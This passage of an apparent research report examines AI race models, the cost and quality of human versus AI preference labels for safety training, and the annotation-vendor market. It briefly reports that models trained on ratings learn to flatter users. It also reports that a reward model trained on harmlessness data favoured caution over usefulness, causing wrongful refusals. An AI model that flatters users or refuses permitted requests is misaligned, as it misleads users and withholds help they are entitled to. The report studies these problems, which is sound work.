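In Gan's single-lab model, making safety research 50 per cent more productive reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent if the lab kept its other choices the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three competing labs into the same 18-month scenario and lets each choose what share of its computing goes into capability research. With the same improvement in safety research, the labs raise that share from 50 to 78 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe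 falls only to 59 per cent. For improvements of between 25 and 100 per cent, the additional capability research cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

The labs speed up because waiting has become less valuable. An extra month lets safety knowledge build up before the next capability arrives, but if that knowledge is already accumulating quickly, there is less danger left to remove. Each lab weighs this benefit against what it would lose by waiting. Under a common rule for all three labs, delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative danger by at least 0.25 per cent a month, which is enough to offset receiving the payoff later. A competing lab requires 8.3 per cent. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, which triples the threshold to 0.75 per cent, and the fear of losing the prize adds 7.5 percentage points.

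The 7.5 depends heavily on the assumed strength of the contest, which Gan sets so that competing labs choose to put half their computing into capability research. Gan also fixes the safety share at 5 per cent, so labs in the model can use up a safety gain only by going faster. The model doesn't address whether they would cut their safety work.

Cheap data might bring more competitors into the race. In this model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs and 81 per cent with four, assuming that adding a lab doesn't by itself change the industry's total danger at a given research share. But competing at the frontier takes enormous computing power, so cheaper labels alone are unlikely to add a fourth contender. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that more resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner, while the effect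 on the risk it carries changes sign at a critical market size. A saving on data gives each firm more to spend, so by their reasoning it could raise or lower the risk depending on the market. They also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result about safety progress. Their two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 for a pause to 1 for a full race. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed g, below 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits for good. Let a be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, b the rate at which it shrinks as the rival's grows, and λ the danger of racing, expressed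 as a constant rate. Then:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)a, racing and keeping a safe pace are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

For instance, when a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace themselves, but neither can bring this about alone, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing.

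Faster safety progress favours restraint by lowering both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 if g rises to 0.9. But it can also reduce λ. If the danger grows with the distance above the threshold, a racing firm faces less danger because it moves away from safety more slowly. As g approaches 1, the extra profit from racing and the extra danger shrink together, so their ratio approaches a fixed value rather than increasingly favouring restraint. With the profit rates above and a discount rate of 3, racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1, even when safety research advances almost as fast as capability, if the danger rises by less than 4 per unit of distance.

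The two models differ mainly in whether rivals can respond to each other. Each of Gan's labs picks one research share for the whole period, so it can't reward a competitor for slowing down. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other and can hold back on the condition that their rivals do too. This works less well when firms keep new AI models secret for a while, because a firm that speeds up can gain a lead before its rival notices. Firms don't pay for safety in either model, so cheaper data enters only as faster progress caused by something outside the model.

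### People playing an AI race

Direct evidence on how people behave in such a race is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them to play as competing companies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis uses 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 units more whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, but it could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the company's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For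 example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent maximum would face a 30 per cent risk.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

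In an exploratory analysis, players tended to copy their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were a little over twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 per cent, so trailing players took more risks. But that estimate was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

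The rules may also explain part of the effect. Setbacks affected only players who won or tied, so someone sure of losing could collect the extra 1.4 units per round at no risk. A real company that trails its rivals and releases an unsafe product can still face lawsuits and lose customers.

The experiment has larger gaps as evidence about AI labs. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The players were individuals in a short online game, without the boards, regulators or reputations that constrain companies. Any harm fell on the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from unsafe AI would fall on others. What players gave up by choosing safety varied only through the setback risk, so the experiment doesn't indicate whether they would have chosen more safety if they had given up less for it. The copying is the most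 useful result for predicting how labs would respond to cheap data. If one lab used its savings to release products sooner, its rivals might do the same. A stronger test of this would need players with an actual safety budget to spend.

### When customers reward safety

All these races become less worrying if a safer product is also a better one. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a low or negative θ, and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. At a θ of −0.5, with α and β still at 0.5, quadrupling both inputs multiplies the odds of safety by 2.8, which would raise a lab's probability of safety from 75 to 89 per cent. Cheaper data that served both capability and safety would then make identical competitors safer.

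Some preference data plausibly works this way. Customers would immediately notice the drop in wrongful refusals that OpenAI achieved with rule-based grading. A business that lets an agent handle its email also has reason to pay for one that ignores malicious instructions. Competition also raised the client firms' safety spending in Tsoy's model.

This reward covers only the harms that customers suffer or can see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of AI-generated intimate images, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed or hard to trace. It also warns that a developer may lose customers to a less cautious one if it delays a release for more testing. A single lab could therefore face a low or negative θ for embarrassing mistakes and a high one for misuse or failures of oversight.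 If so, as labels of every kind get cheaper, competition would push labs to improve the safety that customers pay for, while risks to everyone else could stay the same or grow.

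## Experiments on what human and synthetic labels cost and achieve

Published label prices cover different tasks and very different amounts of judging per label, though economic models can treat the price of data as one number. For simple comparisons, recent AI labels cost about a hundredth as much as human ones. How much of that difference a developer can save on safety training depends on how well the AI labels work and how many of them people still have to check.

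### What one comparison has cost since 2022

Banerjee and colleagues take their human price of $1.30 from a red-teaming project that Anthropic published in 2022, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from chatbots. The workers cost at least $60,000 and produced 39,000 conversations according to the paper, or 45,000 according to the public release, so each conversation cost roughly $1.30 to $1.55. Lee and colleagues based their 2023 price on Google Cloud's human labelling service, which charged about 11 cents per 50 words, or 67 cents for reading a Reddit post and two summaries of it that together averaged 304 words. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimated 10 to 70 cents a pair for trained annotators at the Chinese developer Skywork AI. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, which may have lowered that estimate.

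| Year | Judge | Task | Cost per comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Crowdworkers | Red-teaming conversations | $1.30–$1.55 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| 2023 | Google Cloud's human labellers | Summaries | $0.67 | Lee and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Summaries | $0.06 | Lee and colleagues |
| 2025 | Trained annotators with AI tools | Varied public data | $0.10–$0.70 | Liu and colleagues |
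| 2026 | Qwen-3-32B | Summaries | $0.0194 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen-3-32B | Helpful conversations | $0.0102 | Banerjee and colleagues |

The tasks differ too much for the human prices to show a trend. The AI price for summaries fell about threefold between 2023 and 2026, but this understates how much cheaper judging became. In 2023, six cents paid for GPT-4 to judge a pair twice, once in each order. In 2026, two cents paid for a majority vote over 32 judgments of a pair by Qwen-3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, and for writing the post and both summaries. The cost of a single judgment fell from about 2.9 cents to 0.06 cents, or roughly 48-fold in under three years. The price of a given amount of text read or written by the judge fell even further, about 100-fold, but the newer judge wrote eleven times as much before each verdict.

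Most of the saving per judgment therefore went into extra judgments for each label. With a single vote per pair, a summary label would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. A developer can also respond to cheaper judging by improving its labels without buying more of them.

A developer can also stop buying labels altogether. Lee and colleagues had a model score each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no stored comparisons and no reward model. In 60 per cent of cases, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained in the usual way with the same judge. The cost of judging becomes part of the computing bill, so the developer's recorded spending on labels can fall to zero even though it does as much judging as before.

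AI prices in general have fallen faster than labelling prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, where the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents in under 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the annual fall at 5- to 10-fold. The price per word in the two labelling studies fell a little over fivefold a year. The fall for equal quality was likely steeper, because Qwen-3-32B is probably a better judge than the GPT-4 of 2023.

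Epoch's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and none of them tests how well a model compares two answers. The estimate also tracks the price of a fixed level of ability. A developer that always uses the strongest judge available pays the top price each year, and that price falls less.

All these prices are for comparisons that a careful layperson can make, sometimes with help. Liu and colleagues' annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on a pair, but some pairs required specialist training to rank. The team couldn't afford experts, so it relied on AI models with search tools for those. Safety training has many such cases, such as judging whether an answer about a pathogen would help an attacker, which takes a biologist. At an assumed $100 an hour, five minutes of a biologist's time costs about $8, or six times the crowdworker price. Evidence that an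 AI judge ranks polite refusals well doesn't show that AI can do the biologist's work, so the hundredfold saving applies mainly to the simple part of safety labelling.

### The same budget spent on people or on models

Banerjee and colleagues compared the results of spending equal sums on human and AI labels. Earlier experiments had compared equal numbers of labels, which hides the main advantage of AI labels, their lower price. The team trained three open-weight models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. The budgets for each source were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. They added a $13,000 budget for human data, enough for 10,000 comparisons, to see whether human labels would eventually match the results from AI labels.

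A small model generated the synthetic data by taking on a random persona, writing a conversation or post in that role and producing two candidate answers. Filters for length, repetition and stray commentary removed about half of this data. Qwen-3-32B then voted 32 times on each remaining pair. Generating the helpfulness data cost $16, and judging it cost $1,053.

Each model first learned to imitate the chosen answers and then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won. The team ran everything twice with different samples and got curves of the same shape.

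A budget of $100 buys about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness comparisons or 76 human ones. With synthetic helpfulness data, Llama and Qwen levelled off after the first few hundred dollars. Olmo declined at $1,000, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. The researchers think the plateau was due to the quality of the data rather than its quantity, because further samples from the same generator and judge probably contained less and less new information.

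HelpSteer3, the best human helpfulness dataset, had little effect on the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data still fell short of the best synthetic result for all three models, even at $13,000.

Qwen's summaries also show that training on a small amount of human data can do harm. The untrained model won 41 per cent of its contests. After training on 230 human comparisons, which cost $300, it won 20 per cent. It needed about 6,000 comparisons, costing $7,800, to recover its original win rate, and reached 53 per cent with 12,000. The researchers suggest that a little training damages an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it. If the same is true of safety data, a small developer that can afford only a few hundred human labels might be better off with none, and cheap synthetic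 data would matter most to such developers.

Human data also varied in quality. One dataset's preferences were inferred from Reddit scores, which depend on humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. Training on this dataset made every model worse, even after the team restricted the topics and filtered the scores.

Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, spending 95 to 99 per cent of it on human data. Because the prices differ so much, synthetic helpfulness comparisons outnumbered human ones by almost seven to one at the 95 per cent split. At 99 per cent, the mixture held 9,900 human comparisons, only 100 fewer than the all-human set, and about 12,700 synthetic ones. In nearly every case, training on a mixture produced worse results than training on the better single source. Llama's summaries won 52 to 56 per cent of contests after mixed training, compared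 with 59 per cent after training on human data alone and 72 per cent on synthetic data alone.

The loss of 100 human comparisons can't explain much of this, so the synthetic additions probably interfered with training. Conflicting styles may be one reason. Models trained on human summaries wrote 213 tokens (pieces of words) on average, and those trained on synthetic ones wrote 92. The model trained on a mix wrote only 37, fewer than either.

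The price of human data, $1.30 per sample, is the weakest number in the study. It comes from red-teaming conversations, but the human data in the experiments came from other projects with different costs. HelpSteer3's samples are almost six times as long as those in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so collecting similar ones might well cost more than $1.30 each. The team repeated the analysis with prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and reached the same conclusions. Even at several times that price, the ranking at low budgets would be the same, and human data would only need a larger budget to catch up.

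The price came from safety work, but the study measured no safety outcome. The judge's instructions mentioned avoiding harm, but the test prompts were ordinary requests for help and posts to summarise. A model could lose its ability to refuse dangerous requests without changing its win rate.

### What AI labels did for safety

Lee and colleagues measured harmlessness in an experiment with models from 2023. They had Google's PaLM 2 L, a large model at the time, relabel over 40,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared for Anthropic. They then trained a much smaller model with each set of labels, and people rated each of the models' answers to test prompts as harmless or harmful.

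| Training | Answers rated harmless | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64% | 64% |
| Human labels | 76% | 78% |
| AI labels | 88% | 91% |

At the summarisation prices from the same paper, 40,000 labels would cost about $27,000 from humans and $2,400 from AI. A developer that only wanted to match its earlier safety level could therefore have exceeded it with AI labels and still saved money. However, $27,000 is a small sum for a large AI lab, which suggests that the price of simple labels did not limit safety training at such labs even in 2023.

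The AI labels agreed with the human ones on only about 72 per cent of harmlessness pairs. A reward model trained on the AI labels was slightly worse at predicting human choices than one trained on human labels, with an accuracy of 69.7 per cent compared with 72.1. Yet the final model was more harmless, so agreement with human labels is an imperfect guide to how safe the trained model will be. Perhaps the AI judge consistently applied its one instruction, to pick the more harmful answer, while crowdworkers differed over what counts as harm.

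A fair test of synthetic safety data should also measure how often the model wrongly refuses requests. OpenAI's team measured this in its experiment with rule-based grading, but Lee and colleagues did not.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses a design of this kind to study which safety examples cause false refusals. It combines general instruction data with safety examples and keeps the training settings constant. It then tests how often each model complies with harmful requests, using two collections of prompts, and how often it refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, using two more. A judge model reads the answers and has separate instructions for spotting replies that appear to comply but don't.

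This also makes evaluation cheap, but adds another possible source of error. The researchers checked their judge for harmful requests on 120 examples, half of them refusals. Even if the judge classified all 60 refusals correctly, its true error rate on refusals could be as high as about 5 per cent, which is larger than some of the differences between safety methods.

Safety labels can also do damage when a developer uses them alone. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and tested the models on seven benchmarks. The model trained on Anthropic's human comparisons on harmlessness and red-teaming came last. It picked the answer that ordinary chatbot users preferred only 42 per cent of the time, worse than chance, probably because it had learned to score caution above usefulness. Developers therefore need helpfulness data to balance safety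 data, and cheaper safety labels would be of limited use without it.

### Errors that more labels don't remove

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that an AI judge's bias or overconfidence can distort what the model learns. A calculation shows when using a biased judge is worse than having few human labels.

Suppose people prefer a brief refusal to a lecturing one 60 per cent of the time, and an AI judge does so 55 per cent of the time. Write p for the human rate, q for the judge's rate and n for the number of AI labels on pairs of this kind. If the developer takes the average AI label as its estimate of p, the expected squared error is

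(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n

More AI labels shrink the second term, but the first stays at 0.0025. With m human labels, the error is p(1 − p)/m, which drops below 0.0025 once m passes 96. For this one question, 97 human labels costing $126 have a lower error than any number of AI labels. But if the developer can afford only 10 human labels per question, their error is almost ten times that of a large AI sample.

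Real training is more complicated, because what a reward model learns from one kind of pair affects how it scores others. Still, the calculation fits Banerjee and colleagues' finding that AI labels work better when human labels are spread thinly, but human labels can catch up when there are enough of them to make the judge's bias the larger problem.

A judge's bias towards a summary's position is easy to detect by showing it the same two summaries in both orders. When Lee and colleagues did this, the verdict followed the position instead of the text for 18 per cent of pairs with the largest PaLM 2 model and 56 per cent with the smallest. In these cases, the largest model nearly always favoured the first summary, while the smallest favoured the second. Averaging the results from both orders corrects for this but doubles the cost. The smallest model also agreed with people on only 63 per cent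 of summaries, compared with 78 per cent for the largest, so a developer that saves money by using a weaker judge loses accuracy.

Small differences in label accuracy can visibly affect the trained model. When Lee and colleagues improved the judge's instructions, its agreement with people rose from 76.1 to 78.0 per cent. People preferred the summaries from the model trained on the better labels 59 per cent of the time. The test compared only two models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

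Repeated voting is a less reliable remedy. It removes random variation in the verdicts but leaves any error that the judge makes consistently. In Lee and colleagues' tests, combining 16 varied judgments lowered agreement with people, from 78 to about 73 per cent at the most random setting. Banerjee and colleagues found that 92 per cent of votes on helpfulness pairs matched the majority, which shows that the judge was consistent but not that it was right. They also compared the model they used for evaluation with two of the paper's authors on 50 pairs per task, and it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. However, a different model labelled the training data.

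Factual errors in labels are harder to average out. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that AI judges were less accurate on certain types of task, and that the reward model trained on their labels couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. After training, people preferred the new model's answers more often in side-by-side comparisons, but the share of its answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 per cent, which win rates alone would not have shown. A hybrid method that made the AI labels more reliable on those tasks raised that share by 2.08 per cent.

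Training could pass on a safety judge's blind spots in the same way. Lee and colleagues warned that training can amplify a judge's biases, and recommended carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

### Why curation works where mixing fails

Skywork combined people and models more productively. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, over 99 per cent of which contained text written by models. When they added 12 million of these pairs without checking them, their reward model barely improved.

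The team then built a process in which human labels guide the use of AI ones. Models first described each pair's type of task, how subjective it was and what a good answer would need. People checked a small share of the pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines, code execution and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones to find its mistakes. For each mistake, the team fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A group of AI judges labelled these after reading similar examples that people had already labelled.

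After eight rounds, the team filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. It trained another reward model on human-checked data alone and kept pairs whose labels agreed with that model and at least one other automatic check. In a separate experiment, it trained on the rejected pairs with their labels reversed. People who examined samples agreed with 86 per cent of the decisions to keep a label and 92 per cent of the decisions to reverse one.

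The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models from an earlier version of the project, before the final large-scale stage.

| How the team chose its training pairs | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| AI judges and a reward model only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| AI judges guided by human labels | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

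Banerjee and colleagues mixed human and synthetic pairs without changing any labels. The model learned about only one pair from each human label, and the thousands of synthetic labels around it went uncorrected. In Skywork's process, a human label can expose a weakness in the reward model, serve as an example for the AI judges and help train the model that filters millions of other pairs. People also concentrate on the pairs whose automatic labels are most likely to be wrong. These differences would explain why Lee and colleagues, who pooled human and AI labels for summaries without such a process, got no improvement over human labels alone.

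Skywork's human annotators improved its reward model only slightly when they saw just the conversation and the two answers, raising its score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had written descriptions of what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points with the full protocol and tools. On objective questions, unaided people agreed with the final human-checked labels 81 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for AI judges guided by human examples. That comparison somewhat favours the AI judges, because people had used AI tools to produce the final labels.

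Curation also seems to help with safety. On a test in which a reward model picks the most harmless of several answers, Skywork's earlier model scored 57 per cent and its successor of the same size scored 83 per cent. But this test measures how well the reward model ranks answers. When the team used the reward model to train chatbots, they tested how well the chatbots followed instructions, not whether they refused harmful requests.

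The AI judges in these experiments were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and the team couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale. Today's judges are much better, so they may need less human guidance than Skywork's did. The experiment shows that many cheap labels didn't supply the missing quality, but it doesn't show that people will always have to.

### What human checking still costs

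Fewer than 20 annotators at Skywork completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 pairs in total. At 10 to 70 cents each, those pairs would have cost between $10,000 and $70,000. A large developer could easily afford that, but nine months is longer than the interval between many model releases. At this pace, time may be a greater obstacle to human checking than cost.

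Liu and colleagues suggest how a smaller team could divide $50,000. Half would pay for 50,000 human-checked pairs at 50 cents each, and the other half for 500,000 guided AI labels at 5 cents each. They also include several million automatically filtered pairs at a cent each, but the first two purchases already use the whole budget. Each million filtered pairs would add $10,000, a fifth of the original budget.

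Labs can also save money by sending only some pairs to people. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a system from the research institute Ai2 that predicts which pairs benefit most from human labels. The researchers collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 pairs, trained reward models on different combinations, and fitted a formula that predicts a combination's benchmark score from the kinds of pairs that people labelled. The best combination, with about 37 per cent human labels, beat an all-human set. This is further evidence that carefully chosen mixtures of human and synthetic labels can work.

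The main test was RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and Liu and colleagues found that higher scores on it often didn't lead to higher scores on newer tests. The 37 per cent is therefore best read as an example rather than a rule. The pairs that benefited from human labels included prompts of moderate safety concern and moderately complex requests. Very simple cases may not need a person, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for models.

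Developers can also get more from each human comparison by choosing better pairs. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated ranking 100 items with hidden quality scores. Their method repeatedly pairs items whose contest looks uncertain, because those comparisons give the most information. They measured this information as p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one of the items wins, which gives 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 when one item has a 90 per cent chance. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons to reach an accuracy that random pairing took more than 17,500 to beat. At $1.30 each, that would cut the cost from about $23,000 to $3,000.

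The simulation involved no real annotators or language models, and ranking 100 fixed items is easier than training a reward model to score answers it has never seen. The method saves labels but adds some delay, because it needs each round's results before choosing the next pairs. The delay could matter to a lab on a tight schedule.

Cheap AI labels change a developer's incentives much less if safety data still needs even a moderate share of human labels. Suppose 37 per cent of the labels must come from humans at $1.30 each, and AI supplies the rest at a cent each. The average label then costs 49 cents, so the price has fallen by 63 per cent, instead of the 99 per cent it would fall if AI supplied every label. In the single-lab formula, with β at 0.5, a cost-minimising lab that bought 100,000 human labels before would now buy about 192,000 labels, instead of 2.6 million with AI labels alone.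 About 71,000 of the 192,000 would be human, and the lab's total spending on labels would fall from $130,000 to $94,000.

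## Market and labour evidence from the annotation industry

Annotation vendors have grown quickly, even though AI labels are now cheap enough to replace people in much of the simple judging that RLHF needs. Four of the best-known vendors had combined revenue of about $1.9 billion in 2024 and are on course for roughly $4.6 billion in 2026. Much of the growth seems to come from work by programmers, bankers and doctors that can cost hundreds of dollars per item. Vendors' revenue is therefore a rough guide to what developers kept buying from people as simple labels became cheaper, but not to how much they bought for safety.

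### What vendors earn and what they keep

Surge AI, Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake are private companies, so most revenue figures come from leaks or from people who know their finances. *Feeding the machine* (The Verge, December 2025) puts 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion for Surge and $870 million for Scale. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, attribute the Scale figure to Bloomberg, which also reported that Scale expected $2 billion in 2025. Scale probably fell well short of that, since its target for 2026 was only "more than $1 billion", according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) reports that Surge's revenue was $1.4 billion in 2025.

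The figures for Mercor are firmer, because The Information saw the company's financial documents. Customers paid it $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. Its 2025 revenue was therefore about $360 million, although its chief executive had announced "annualised" revenue of $500 million in September 2025. Annualised revenue scales up revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it can be far higher than what customers have paid.

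Handshake began as a job site for students and entered the AI data business in early 2025. Two people familiar with its finances told The Information that its annualised revenue from AI training was $550 million in January 2026 and later rose to nearly $1 billion. The Verge had reported $150 million for November 2025. Either the business more than tripled between November and January or the two outlets' figures measure different things.

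| Vendor | Period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Full year |
| Scale AI | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Company target |
| Surge AI | 2024 | Over $1 billion | Full year |
| Surge AI | 2025 | $1.4 billion | Full year |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $360 million | Full year |
| Mercor | January to June 2026 | $614 million | Half year |
| Handshake | January 2026 | $550 million | Annualised |
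| Handshake | Later in 2026 | Nearly $1 billion | Annualised |

The $4.6 billion total for 2026 is the sum of twice Mercor's first-half figure, Handshake's latest annualised figure, Scale's target, and Surge's 2025 figure, assumed to be unchanged in 2026.

These are mostly gross figures, which include the money that vendors pass on to workers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Mercor charges a flat percentage fee and pays out a large part of the rest. According to TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*, Mercor says Surge and Scale count revenue the same way. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, August 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) puts Mercor's payments to contractors at more than $4 million a day, while its gross revenue averaged $3.4 million a day in the first half of the year. Revenue must have grown since June, or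 the company counts only working days, but most of the money evidently goes to workers. Gross revenue is still the better measure of what developers spend on human data, though it greatly overstates what the vendors themselves earn.

Market-research firms often publish totals for "data annotation" that are far below the combined revenue of these four companies. Differences in definition probably explain most of the gap. A report on annotation software leaves out the pay of the people who use it, and a report on labelled images and text may leave out tasks that experts write from scratch. If a customer pays $100 million and the vendor passes on 70 per cent, a market-research firm that counts only the vendor's fee records $30 million. Forecasts that extend an older trend would also miss Handshake, which had no AI data business before 2025.

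### How much each developer spends

Investors and industry insiders told The Verge that AI labs spent over $10 billion on human data in 2025, and that about five companies accounted for the vast majority. That would be close to $2 billion each. ARI, a policy group, puts the figure at roughly $1 billion a year for each leading lab in its white paper *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), citing TIME magazine. OpenAI's internal forecasts were lower still, at $500 million for training data in 2026 and less in later years, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*.

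The three figures may not cover the same things, since OpenAI could count its own staff or its simulated software under other headings. The $10 billion is also hard to reconcile with the vendors' revenue. In 2025, Surge took in $1.4 billion, Mercor $360 million and Scale at most the $2 billion it had hoped for. Smaller vendors such as Turing and Invisible would have to account for most of the remaining $6 billion, so the estimate could well be too high. People have also repeated the estimate without its context. The Verge's Online Journalism Awards entry, *The invisible labor of AI*, can be read as saying that Mercor's data alone costs $10 billion a year, nearly 30 times what Mercor's customers paid in 2025.

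Vendor revenue also leaves out the human labelling that developers do themselves. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes how Meta drafted engineers into a 6,500-person unit to label data. If other developers did the same, vendor revenue could fall while the total cost of human data rose.

### What the money buys

People's ratings of chatbot answers are a crude training signal. *Feeding the machine* explains that models trained on them easily learn to tell users they have made an excellent point, but struggle more to learn to check facts against reliable sources. Even when experts do the rating, the answers often only sound more expert. Developers have therefore started paying for rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer to a particular task must contain.

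In one example from an OpenAI medical benchmark, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour. The rubric gives the model credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. Experts often spend ten hours or more on a single rubric, and people in the industry say labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run.

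At an assumed $100 an hour, a ten-hour rubric costs $1,000, and 100,000 of them cost $100 million. A grader model can apply each rubric as often as training requires, much as OpenAI's grader applied refusal rules in Mu and colleagues' experiment. If the model grades 10,000 answers with each rubric, the expert's work costs 10 cents per answer. Cheap AI judging makes this kind of human work more valuable, because a $1,000 rubric is hardly worth buying to grade a handful of answers. This may be why demand for people rose while AI took over their simplest work. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, told The Verge that labs still buy the older kinds of data, and called the different kinds "almost complementary".

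Developers also buy simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement learning environments, where a model can practise a task and get feedback. Palazzolo's *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup* describes startups that build copies of Salesforce and Excel for this purpose. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, according to Barber and Denain in Epoch AI's newsletter. Researchers told The Information that contracts with startups range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and that individual teams at some labs sign their own.

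*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430 at seven yuan to the dollar) for one record of how a user behaved in an application. A record of every step in a whole work task can sell for around 10,000 yuan ($1,400). Even the cheapest of these records costs about a hundred times as much as a human comparison in Banerjee and colleagues' study, and more than ten thousand times as much as an AI one.

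Total spending on human data rose as the price of a simple label fell, but developers are buying a different product, so the rise doesn't show that the price elasticity was above one. The revenue figures can't show whether developers responded to cheaper preference labels by buying twice as many or a thousand times as many.

### Chinese developers buy from the same vendors

American vendors also sell to Chinese labs. By a widely repeated estimate, the six largest labs together spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* traces the estimate to Forbes, which heard it from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. If the estimate is right, each lab spends about $83 million on average, a twelfth of ARI's figure for a leading lab.

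In a November 2026 investigation, the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with work for Chinese labs. It reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, but the evidence against the nine varied. ChinaTalk didn't establish that any of the sales involved hacking or biology, where such training could be dangerous. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers.

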